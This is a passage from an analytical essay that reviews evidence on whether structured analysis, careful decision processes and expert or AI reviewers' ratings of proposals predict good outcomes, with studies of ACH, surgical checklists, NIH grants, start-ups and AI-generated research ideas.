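ACH has no place for the odds before the evidence, so it ignores base rates. It also ranks hypotheses only by the evidence against them and ignores the evidence for them. Suppose four clues are each four times as likely if A is true, and a fifth is four times as likely if B is true. If the clues are independent and the hypotheses start out equally likely, the evidence favours A by 4⁴/4, or 64 to 1. But an analyst might give A four ratings of +2 and one of −2 for the fifth clue, and give B one rating of −1 and otherwise zeros or better. ACH would then rank B first, because its negative ratings total −1 and A's total −2. ACH also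 doesn't define "consistent", so two analysts can follow it faithfully and fill in the table differently.

Heuer's rule borrows from the philosophy of science, where a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. A single report can rarely disprove the kind of claim that intelligence analysts assess, such as that a particular country is building a bomb.

U.S. intelligence agencies adopted structured analytic techniques without much testing. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that no agency routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. The few earlier experiments had mixed results. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate in one experiment but made little difference in another. In a 2004 experiment, analysis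 of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced bias only in people who were not professional analysts. Artner and colleagues did find, in a small sample of intelligence reports, that those using structured techniques considered a wider range of possible outcomes. That may be valuable to readers, but it does not show that the reports were more accurate.

### Testing it on analysts

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a better test. The researchers randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, either to learn ACH in a half-day session and use it, or to use any approach they liked. The control group had its ACH training afterwards.

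The task had a calculable answer. A captured man belonged to one of four fictional tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. Analysts received twelve facts about him, such as his languages and religion, and how common each was in every tribe. If the clues are independent, Bayes' theorem gives these chances:

| Tribe | Share of population | Chance that he belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
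| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The twelve clues fit Acanda and Conda about equally well. Conda is almost six times as likely mainly because it has six times as many people, so a method that ignores population shares cannot reliably tell them apart.

Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH picked Conda, compared with 8 of the 24 control analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Only 3 analysts in the ACH group used the population shares at all, compared with 13 in the control group. The ACH group's probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points and the control group's by 21, while random numbers would have been wrong by 33. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. But the plausible effects of ACH range from about 2 points better to about 11 points worse, so a large benefit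 on this task is very unlikely.

The ACH analysts reasoned better in some respects. Fifteen of them checked how much their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with only one control analyst. They were also much better at recognising which clues were informative. Their ratings of the clues correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. Control analysts who recognised the useful clues gave more accurate probabilities, but this relationship almost vanished in the ACH group. The method seems to have helped people find the good evidence without giving them a good way to combine it.

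Just 5 of the 25 analysts followed the method's rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most weighed the evidence for and against, which is more sensible. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their table, so a supervisor reading the table would have learned little about how they decided. In the control group, the conclusion followed from the earlier working in all 16 cases that the researchers could check.

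Correcting the answers afterwards helped far more than the required method. The probabilities analysts gave the four tribes added up to an average of 177% with ACH and 154% without. When the researchers adjusted each set of answers to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Part of this improvement is arithmetic, since the same corrections also improved random numbers, but they required no training or change in how analysts thought.

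A defender of ACH could object that the task was too tidy. It supplied all the hypotheses and the exact probabilities, whereas Heuer wanted to help analysts who settle on one explanation too early in a confusing case. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH ought to work best on a tidy problem. That expectation is reasonable, but the trial did not establish it and can't rule out benefits it did not measure. The trial also scored the analysts against a calculation, so it tested how well they used the evidence, and bad luck could not explain wrong answers.

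### How common is the bias?

Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, studied the table itself by giving 161 students and staff at a British university the same evidence about two hypotheses in three layouts. They designed the problem so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis, and people who gave weight to contrary evidence would choose the other.

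With ACH's layout, 62% of participants chose the answer that suggests confirmation bias, compared with 67% of those given plain paragraphs. Only 39% chose it when the researchers swapped the table's rows and columns, putting hypotheses down the side and evidence across the top. Perhaps it is easier to read along a row about one hypothesis at a time. The study needs repeating, but if the result holds up, agencies have been teaching a less effective layout for decades.

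The researchers then gave similar problems, in the ACH layout, to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Only 19% appeared to rely on supporting evidence alone, while 66% balanced the evidence on both sides. ACH can't do much to correct a bias that most of the participants didn't have. Dhami and colleagues also describe a trial by other researchers with 191 law students, in which ACH made no difference to how students judged a suspect's guilt. Students in both groups already looked mainly for evidence that could clear the suspect.

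### Recommended care and hospital deaths

Evidence from hospitals is closer to the minister's problem because the outcomes are deaths rather than Brier scores. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, publishes how often hospitals give recommended treatments, such as aspirin after a heart attack. In 2006, Werner and Bradlow compared these figures with death rates at 3,657 hospitals, after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

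Hospitals that followed the recommendations more closely had slightly lower death rates. For heart attacks, the death rate at a hospital at the 75th percentile of adherence was 0.6 percentage points lower after 30 days, and 1.2 points lower after a year, than at a hospital at the 25th percentile. For heart failure and pneumonia, the differences were at most half a point.

Randomised trials show that aspirin saves lives after a heart attack, but if most hospitals already give it to nearly everyone, it can't explain much of the difference in their results. The measures also covered only a few parts of care, and a patient's survival depends on many others, such as how quickly staff notice that something is wrong. So each item on a process measure can be well founded and the total score can still be a poor guide to choosing a hospital. And since nobody assigned hospitals to follow the recommendations,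 even the small difference might reflect better staff or more money.

### Two studies of the surgical checklist

Studies of surgical checklists come closer to testing an intervention. Before and after an operation, the team stops to confirm things like the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the number of sponges. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Each period included just under 4,000 patients, so roughly 56 died before the checklist was introduced and 32 after.

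Five years later, Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the province had told hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists. Across more than 200,000 operations, deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough to make anything close to the earlier halving of deaths very unlikely in Ontario, but it could not rule out a reduction in deaths of up to about a fifth.

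Several explanations could be true at once. Before the change, patients in the first study died about twice as often as those in the second, and some of its hospitals were in poor countries, so there was more room for improvement. Both studies compared hospitals before and after the change, without a randomly chosen control group. In the first, surgical teams may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching, or care may have been improving anyway.

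The explanation that matters most for process accountability is that the two groups of hospitals may have done different things. Haynes and colleagues worked with local teams to introduce the checklist and checked what happened in the operating room. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but staff can tick a box on a form without doing the check, such as counting the sponges.

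## Do organisations that decide carefully get better results?

A surgical checklist covers a routine that hospitals repeat thousands of times a year. Companies and governments also face decisions that come up only once, such as whether to build a factory or blockade an island. Researchers have studied these by collecting a few dozen of them, scoring how carefully people made each one, and comparing the scores with the outcomes.

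### Fifty-two company decisions

Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter?*, followed 52 strategic decisions in 24 companies. They used surveys to measure procedural rationality and political behaviour in each decision. Procedural rationality is how thoroughly managers look for relevant information and how far they rely on analysing it. Political behaviour is managers' use of power, bargaining and hidden information to get what they personally want. Managers judged each decision's success against goals they had set for it in advance.

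Dean and Sharfman found that decisions worked out better when they involved more analysis and less politics, even after controlling for how favourable the company's environment was and how well the company carried out the decision. These are sensible controls, since a recession or a botched launch can ruin a good choice. But controlling for implementation may hide part of the benefit of a careful process, because managers who took part in a fair discussion may work harder to make the decision succeed.

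The sample is small for measuring modest effects. Even if all 52 decisions were independent, an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.53. The decisions came from only 24 companies, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

In *Political Behavior Does Not (always) Undermine Strategic Decision-Making*, Shepherd, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2019) studied 117 strategic decisions and found that politics harmed decision quality less in management teams whose executives shared power and worked closely together. They argue that researchers should examine individual decisions, as Dean and Sharfman did, because the same firm can decide carefully one month and carelessly the next. A firm's total profit also depends on many things besides any one decision.

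### When more analysis helps

Conditions can change before managers finish analysing them. Management researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether managers in fast-changing industries should therefore avoid comprehensiveness, which means gathering and analysing information widely.

In two 1984 studies, one with Terence Mitchell, James Fredrickson found that firms that made decisions more comprehensively did better in the stable paint industry and worse in the unstable forest-products industry. He argued that managers in a stable industry can work out which factors matter, but that opportunities and threats in an unstable industry change too fast to understand.

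Kathleen Eisenhardt's case studies of microcomputer companies in the late 1980s suggested the opposite. The executives who decided fastest used more information than the slow ones and compared more options at once, and their companies performed better. These executives relied more on current figures about their own operations and competitors than on long-range forecasts. But she studied only a handful of companies, and Fredrickson's comparison involved two industries that differ in many ways besides stability.

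Later studies did not settle the matter. Forbes (2007), in *Reconsidering the strategic implications of decision comprehensiveness*, reviewed nine of them, including these six:

| Sample | When did more analysis go with better results? |
|---|---|
| 79 business units | In turbulent industries, for profitability only |
| 101 manufacturers | In fast-changing environments only |
| 62 manufacturers | In fast-changing environments with plentiful resources |
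| 52 decisions in 24 manufacturers (Dean and Sharfman) | In stable and unstable environments alike |
| 70 decisions in 38 manufacturers | On most measures; the study did not compare environments |
| A laboratory simulation of a business | Not in an unstable environment |

The first three contradict Fredrickson, and the simulation is closer to his view. Forbes thinks the researchers disagreed partly because they used "unstable" for two different problems. Sometimes managers lack facts that they could get, so more research helps. At other times they don't know how their choices lead to results, and more facts may only give them more theories to choose from.

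He proposes that analysis improves decisions only when relevant information is both plentiful and clear in meaning. A start-up in a new industry may have too little information, and may not even know who its competitors are. A film studio has lots of data about past films, but the meaning of that data may be unclear because people can explain the same hit in many ways.

This could explain why analysis helped Dean and Sharfman's companies, which made things like steel, footwear and paint. But Forbes offers it as a proposal for others to test, and says that applying it to the older studies is speculative. If the proposal is right, Anna's memo might deserve more trust on some points than on others, because there is a lot of clear evidence about what blood-pressure pills do but much less about whether people in ordinary towns will keep taking them.

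Most of the nine studies also measured the whole firm's performance, although their theories were about the quality of decisions. Forbes notes that analysis can raise performance without improving any decision, for example by making a firm look more legitimate to the people who provide its resources. A bank might lend to a company because its plan looks sound, and the company might then prosper because of the loan, even if the plan is bad.

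Studies of formal planning have a similar weakness. In a 2019 meta-analysis, George, Walker and Monster combined the results of 31 studies of strategic planning in companies and public bodies. They found a moderate positive relationship between planning and performance. Combining studies gives a more precise estimate of the average relationship, but it can't show whether planning caused the better performance if the original studies couldn't.

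### Presidents in a crisis

In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises between 1947 and 1973. They scored the handling of each crisis for seven symptoms of poor decision-making, such as considering too few options, searching poorly for information and ignoring the risks of the favoured plan. Outside experts rated how each crisis affected American interests and whether it increased international conflict.

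Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both measures, but with only 19 cases, the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. For example, a correlation of 0.5 in a sample that small would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.78.

The scoring is also disputed. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best documented of the 19. He argued that new evidence showed Herek and colleagues' sources to be incomplete, and he questioned their criteria for a good process and their conclusions. If the best-documented case has this problem, the others may too. Herek and colleagues discussed the case again in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

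Researchers may not agree on what counts as one decision. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of research on groupthink (the tendency of close-knit groups to agree too quickly), describes an analysis by McCauley that treats the Cuban missile crisis as two decisions. Kennedy's advisers quickly agreed that they needed a tough military response, then carefully debated what form it should take before choosing a naval blockade. McCauley classed the first decision as groupthink and the second as a model of how to avoid it. A researcher who gives the whole crisis one score has to decide how much each part counts.

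Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, tested whether careful decisions have better outcomes, using 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. None of these were among the earlier 19 crises. They used detailed case studies to score how each decision was made and asked 21 foreign-policy experts to rate the outcomes. Better-structured groups and better handling of information were associated with better outcomes for national interests and for the level of conflict.

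Schafer and Crichlow found little sign that difficult crises explain both sloppy decisions and bad outcomes. Stress, time pressure and other features of the situation had little relationship with either outcomes or how well people handled information. But a crisis can be difficult in other ways, such as having a powerful opponent. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) partly addresses this. It found that leaders' traits, the structure of their advisory teams and the political context affected how much violence the United States used, even after allowing for differences in power and the setting of the conflict, although the amount of violence is not a measure of success.

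The link is weaker among ordinary teams. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied 30 teams in organisations facing an impending crisis. Symptoms of defective decision-making did not predict team performance, and one group of groupthink symptoms was associated with better performance. The lack of a relationship isn't strong evidence against careful decision-making, because a study of 30 teams would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about a third of the time. The association with better performance is harder to dismiss, though it may mean that some of what researchers call groupthink is just a team believing in its work.

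Some people may need to decide faster rather than more carefully. In *Tell It Like It Is*, Kelman, Sanders and colleagues found that outstanding executives in the US federal government valued decisiveness more than a control group did. They suggest that too much analysis may be at least as great a danger in government as groupthink. The finding does not prove that decisiveness improves executives' results, but it is a reason not to assume that more deliberation is always better.

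### Did the result change the description of the process?

Anyone who studies a decision years later has to rely on people who know how it turned out. In his 2007 book *The Halo Effect*, the business professor Phil Rosenzweig argued that knowing the outcome distorts much of the research on why companies succeed. When the technology company Cisco was growing fast, journalists praised its strategy and its attention to customers. After its share price collapsed, they described the company as disorganised and arrogant. If a researcher had used these articles to measure how well Cisco was managed, the measure would mostly have reflected its share price.

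An experiment published by the psychologist Barry Staw in 1975 shows that people's beliefs about how well their group performed affect how they describe it. Staw had small groups estimate a company's future sales and earnings, then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. People who believed their group had succeeded remembered it as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating.

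When people describe a decision process after learning its result, the result changes what they report about the process as well as how they judge it, so the effect is related to outcome bias but broader. Even a small distortion can produce a sizeable correlation. Suppose careful decisions turn out no better than careless ones, but knowing the result accounts for 10% of the variance in people's ratings of the process. Those ratings would then have a correlation of about 0.32 (√0.10) with success.

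Dean and Sharfman followed decisions over time, so they could record the process before the result was known, which surveys that ask about process and performance together cannot do. Setting the goals beforehand also made it harder to redefine failure as success. But the managers still judged whether they had met those goals, and people who fought hard for a decision may be reluctant to call it a failure.

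In the crisis studies, outside experts rated the outcomes, so presidents and their advisers weren't grading themselves. But this doesn't keep knowledge of the outcomes from biasing the process scores. Historians know that the Bay of Pigs invasion failed, and they may look harder for warnings that Kennedy's advisers ignored than if it had succeeded. A researcher who scores the process from their books will pick up this bias even without seeing the experts' ratings.

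The halo effect is less of a problem in laboratory studies. In the business simulation that Forbes reviewed, the researchers calculated how rational participants' decisions were from what they did. The disadvantage is that a simulated company has no real customers.

Studies of existing companies can also miss the ones that failed. Suppose 100 careful companies all survive and earn a return of 10%. Of another 100 companies that are reckless, half earn 25% and half go bankrupt and lose everything. The reckless companies' average return is −37.5%, but a researcher who surveys only the survivors will find that reckless companies earn 25% and careful ones 10%. Leaving out failed companies can also make care look better than it is, if some careful companies went bankrupt because they took too long to decide.

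Finally, successful companies may decide more carefully because they can afford to. A profitable company can hire analysts and give its managers a month to think, while one that is running out of money may have to decide within days. Forbes points out that many of the studies measured process and performance at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Walter, Kellermanns and Lechner (2012) report that careful analysis mattered to the success of 103 alliances between high-technology companies, but they too collected their data at a single point in time. Asking managers about their decisions before measuring performance would help, but a company that was already doing well might still plan more and go on doing well.

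### Teaching founders to think like scientists

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments in which 759 firms, many of them very new, received free business training. Half the firms, chosen at random, learned to treat their business ideas as theories. They had to explain why an idea should work, make predictions that could turn out false, test them, and change their minds if necessary.

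The other half attended the same number of sessions with the same instructors. They learned the same tools, such as customer interviews, surveys and a one-page chart of a business model, but could use them however they liked. The experiments therefore tested a way of reasoning against ordinary business training.

One founder in the scientific group sold consumer electronics. He believed that customers didn't understand the technology and only wanted to solve a problem. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others as plain products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards came to make up a third of his business.

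Research assistants telephoned the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months in Italy and 9 in London. The table shows how much the scientific training added to the share of founders who abandoned their projects and to average revenue:

| Trial | Firms | Abandoned project (percentage points) | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 | +€1,517 |
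| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 | +€6,999 |

Overall, 34% of firms gave up their projects, so the training raised the rate from roughly 29% to 39%. The evidence for this is fairly convincing because the effect appeared in every trial, and chance would rarely produce one this large in the combined data.

The evidence on revenue is weaker. The average firm earned about €16,000, and firms in the scientific group earned an average of €7,000 more than those in the other group, a difference of over 50%. But the plausible range for this difference is from less than €1,000 to about €13,000, and only the Turin trial gave a clear result on its own. Many firms earned nothing, while the most successful earned €1.49 million. That firm alone added about €3,900 to the average of whichever group it was in. Founders also reported their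 own revenue, which doesn't show whether their firms made a profit.

The extra €7,000 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.04 between getting the scientific training and revenue, because revenue varied a lot between firms for other reasons.

The research assistants also scored how scientifically each founder reasoned, on a scale from 0 to 5. Training raised the score by an average of 0.32, a modest change in founders' habits. The scores had a correlation of 0.11 with revenue. The assistants asked about reasoning and revenue in the same series of calls, so they could have scored a founder's reasoning higher because they knew the revenue was high, which would inflate the correlation. This bias could not have created the difference between the groups in the same way, because founders were assigned to them at random.

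Camuffo and colleagues estimate that raising a founder's score by one point would add about €20,000 in revenue. This assumes that the training affected revenue only by making founders more scientific. The estimate overstates the effect of the reasoning if the training also made founders more enthusiastic, or if instructors who knew which group they were teaching tried harder with the scientific one.

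In the first Milan trial, published in 2020, the scientific group made more radical pivots, meaning major changes to what they sold or to whom, but this did not recur in the three later trials. Across all four, the training made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice, with no clear effect on the average number of pivots. An earlier working paper on the same 759 firms, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, summarised the result as fewer pivots. The researchers devised their explanation after seeing the data, so it needs a new test.

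Camuffo and colleagues explain this by two effects of scientific reasoning. It helps founders find their better ideas sooner, which should make them less likely to quit. It also makes them more aware of what could go wrong, so they require a higher chance of success before they commit. A founder who thinks an idea has a 30% chance will go ahead if their minimum is 25%, but not if it is 40%. If the next idea seems unlikely to reach 40% either, the founder gives up. Because more founders quit after the training, Camuffo and colleagues conclude that the extra doubt had a larger effect than the better search.

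Other teams need to repeat the experiments. FORRT's replication atlas lists one successful replication of the 2020 trial, but that is the 2024 paper, which is by largely the same researchers and includes the original 116 firms in its total of 759.

### How much of the benefit comes from stopping?

Camuffo and colleagues count giving up as a good result because it saves founders from spending more time and money on projects that will fail. Similarly, forecasters' reasoning scores were more useful for identifying the worst forecasts than the best ones. Careful reasoning may particularly help people spot bad ideas.

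The extra €7,000 in revenue must have come from what founders sold, mostly in the projects they kept going. Abandoning a project adds nothing to its revenue and ends any later sales it might have made. The money founders saved by stopping projects is an additional benefit, which the experiments did not measure.

Comparing only the surviving projects would exaggerate the revenue gap between the groups, because the training removed more of the weak projects from the average. If the abandoned projects had earned nothing, the survivors' average revenue would be about €32,000 in the scientific group and €17,000 in the other, a gap twice as large as the real one.

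The value of quitting depends on what the abandoned projects would have earned. Suppose the training makes ten more founders in every hundred quit, and each avoids wasting €20,000 of effort. That is worth €2,000 per founder trained. But if one of the ten instead gave up a business that would have made €200,000, that loss exceeds the €180,000 saved by the other nine. Founders who demand more evidence will reject more good ideas as well as more bad ones, and the experiments can't show how many of each.

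Besides reasoning well about the evidence they had, these founders collected new evidence from customers, often within weeks, and could change course when it was disappointing. The minister can ask Anna to run a small trial in ordinary towns before committing to the full programme. The trial might show quite soon that patients are not taking their pills, though not how many lives the programme will save.

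## Can reviewers tell from a proposal which project will succeed?

Even a small trial costs money, so someone has to decide from written proposals which ideas to test. Scientists, investors and software companies make these choices regularly, and their track records provide the closest human comparison to approving an AI system's plan before anyone carries it out.

### Forty-three research ideas

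In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out research ideas that reviewers had already rated. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or write better code.

Each researcher chose a topic, was randomly assigned an idea, and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew who or what had produced the ideas.

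The first ratings came from the team's earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, in which reviewers judged the AI ideas more novel than the experts'. These are the average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers did the work:

| | Experts' ideas: before | after | AI ideas: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
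| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas above the experts' ideas on all four measures before the projects were carried out, and below them on all four afterwards. The study shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas by much more than the experts' ideas. With only 43 ideas, the final differences could be due to chance, so the experts' ideas may not have been better. The optimizer's curse probably doesn't explain the overrating, because the team assigned ideas at random instead of picking the highest-rated ones.

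Within each group, the first scores were poor predictors of the second. Expected and actual effectiveness correlated at 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the experts' ideas. For overall scores, the correlations were −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the experts' ideas. AI ideas that excited the first reviewers more tended to excite later reviewers less (−0.32). But the samples are tiny, and a correlation of 0.17 among 24 ideas is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54. Different reviewers also gave the later scores, and their differing tastes would weaken the correlations even if the first reviewers had judged well.

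### Why the scores fell

Reviewers reading a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One predicted a solid paper, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", and admitted that success was hard to predict. When results were available, nearly all the reviewers considered them, and many gave low scores to methods that barely improved on simple alternatives.

Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high running costs, which they had almost entirely overlooked when they read the proposals. A careful reader could have spotted some of these problems in the proposal, so part of the fall came from reviewers misjudging how sound the plans were rather than from experiments turning out badly.

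Some AI proposals included work that was hard to carry out. Six called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The plan to use native speakers was a main reason for the early excitement about one of these proposals, and a later reviewer criticised the project's lack of human judges. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. But when Si and colleagues left out the six altered projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

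The difference between the two groups is the most worrying part for anyone who approves AI plans. A ministry might learn from years of human memos that plans rated 6 for effectiveness usually deserve about a 6. It would then trust the same rating too much for an AI system's plan. The agent used a 2024 model, and newer models may propose better ideas, but the ministry would have to carry some of them out to check.

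### Medical research grants

Grant agencies have much larger archives. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a panel of scientists scores each application, and the agency converts the score to a percentile. Lower is better, so a percentile of 5 means that about 5% of applications did as well or better.

In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha matched 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008 with the publications, citations and patents that followed. Among applicants with similar careers, in the same field and year, a review score about 10 points worse (one standard deviation) was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. Panels' scores reflected more than applicants' reputations. Controlling for applicants' earlier publications reduced the difference in citations only from 20% to 15%, and also controlling for their institutions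 and past grants hardly changed it.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more negative conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variance in productivity. If someone picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the scores would put them in the right order 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

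The two papers' results nearly agree, although they sound contradictory. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08. The equivalent figure for Fang and colleagues is about 0.09. An agency that funds thousands of projects would be foolish to give up a 15% difference in citations, but a panel choosing between two strong applications can barely tell which will do better.

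### The proposals that nobody funded

Both analyses leave out rejected applications, since nobody knows what those projects would have produced. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) covers 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded 17% of them, and 97% of the funded ones had scored 30 or better.

This restricted range can hide a strong relationship. Lindner and Nakamura give the example of the psychologist Thorndike's test for trainee pilots. Scores correlated 0.64 with finishing the training, but among the 13% of applicants with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18. These top applicants all had similar scores, so other differences between them had more effect on who finished.

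How much the restriction lowers the correlation depends on assumptions that nobody can check. If scores and citations would both follow bell curves with every application funded by the NIH, a correlation of 0.09 among the top fifth would correspond to about 0.19 among all applications. If citations instead fell by the same amount with every percentile point, the correlation among all applications would be about 0.4.

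The weakly scored projects that were funded were also unusual. NIH staff chose about 15% of funded applications out of score order, usually because they saw something promising in them, and negotiated changes with the applicants before funding them. The original score stayed attached to the improved project, which makes reviewers look less accurate than they were. In Li and Agha's data, among the few funded grants with scores above 50, those with worse scores received more citations.

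In the forecasting evidence, reasoning scores were better at finding bad forecasts than good ones. Li and Agha found the reverse with grant scores, which helped to identify the most influential research but did not help to screen out papers that hardly anyone cited. These results are hard to compare because panels normally reject about half of all applications without discussing them, so most of the weakest projects were gone before Li and Agha's comparison began.

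Lindner and Nakamura work at the NIH centre that manages most of these reviews, so they have an interest in defending the reviews, but their statistical point is correct. A proper test would fund some applications at random from across the whole range of scores. Until someone does this, we can't tell from the low correlations whether panels are good at rejecting hopeless projects.

The restricted figure is more relevant, though, to a minister who has already rejected the bad plans. She is choosing between Anna's memo and Ben's, both from competent advisers, and grant reviewers do poorly at this kind of choice. Fang and colleagues suggest that panels could save time by identifying the top fifth of applications and awarding grants among them by lottery.

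Citations are a doubtful measure of success as well. Scientists often cite whatever supports their argument, and some papers with more than 1,000 citations report findings that other researchers cannot reproduce. Li and Agha would have preferred to link grants to patients' health and survival, which the minister also cares about.

### Start-ups

Investors' opinions of a start-up can be self-fulfilling, because start-ups that impress investors get their money. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) largely avoids this problem. In the study, 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives rated 537 ventures from short summaries, without meeting the founders, and the founders never saw the ratings.

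The experts could distinguish better ventures from worse ones only in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, where their ratings also contained information beyond the basic facts in the summaries. In an earlier version of the paper, Scott and colleagues report no evidence of such skill for consumer websites and business software. They trace the experts' success to ideas backed by documented intellectual capital, presumably things like patents. The experts did not need to know the particular industry or science to make useful judgments as a group.

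One possible reason is that a competent reader can check whether a medical device solves a known technical problem, but an app's success depends on what millions of strangers will enjoy. A ten-year health programme falls between the two, since it depends on both the drug and patients' habits.

### Changes to websites

Software companies can quickly test whether an idea works by showing a new version of a page to randomly chosen visitors and the old version to everyone else. Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reports that fewer than a third of ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve, and that the share was even lower at Bing, the company's search engine. Dmitriev (2016), in slides about Microsoft's experiments, reports that a third of ideas helped, a third made no detectable difference and a third did harm.

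*The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (Stitch Fix, 2021) collects worse figures from other companies. Netflix believed that 90% of its ideas were wrong, Booking.com said nine out of ten failed to improve its measures, and Google reported a failure rate as high as 96.1%. Companies also miss good ideas. One change at Bing raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, but nobody had appreciated its value before the test.

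It is tempting to conclude that these teams can't judge ideas, but success rates alone don't show that. The companies mostly tested ideas that somebody thought worth building. If 10% of those succeeded and only 2% of the rejected ones would have, the teams chose well. Popular websites are also hard to improve because their owners made the obvious improvements long ago. (Some successes may even be flukes. At the usual statistical threshold, about 2.5% of useless changes look like improvements, and Google's success rate was only 3.9%.)

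The figures do provide a base rate, and when that rate is low, even a good reviewer's approval is much less reassuring. Suppose 10% of ideas work, and a reviewer approves 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 ideas, the reviewer approves 80 that work and 180 that don't, so only 31% of the approved ideas succeed. That is about three times the success rate of choosing at random, but most of the approved ideas still fail. These failures are a bigger problem for a ministry that may pay for them for ten years than for a software company that can discard them after two weeks of testing.

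### AI reviewers that agree with experts

AI systems can now generate far more proposals than people have time to review, so researchers are testing whether other AI systems can review them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

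Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even Fable 5's result could be mostly luck.

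Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A commenter on an online post about *TASTE* estimated that the human experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that they or the models could have given a considered opinion.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. Suppose the experts' favourite would turn out better 60% of the time. A model that always agreed with them would score 100% on TASTE but pick the better project only 60% of the time, while a model that foresaw every result would score 60%, the same as Fable 5. We would need to know how often the experts are right before using a TASTE score to measure foresight.

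### AI systems that predict results

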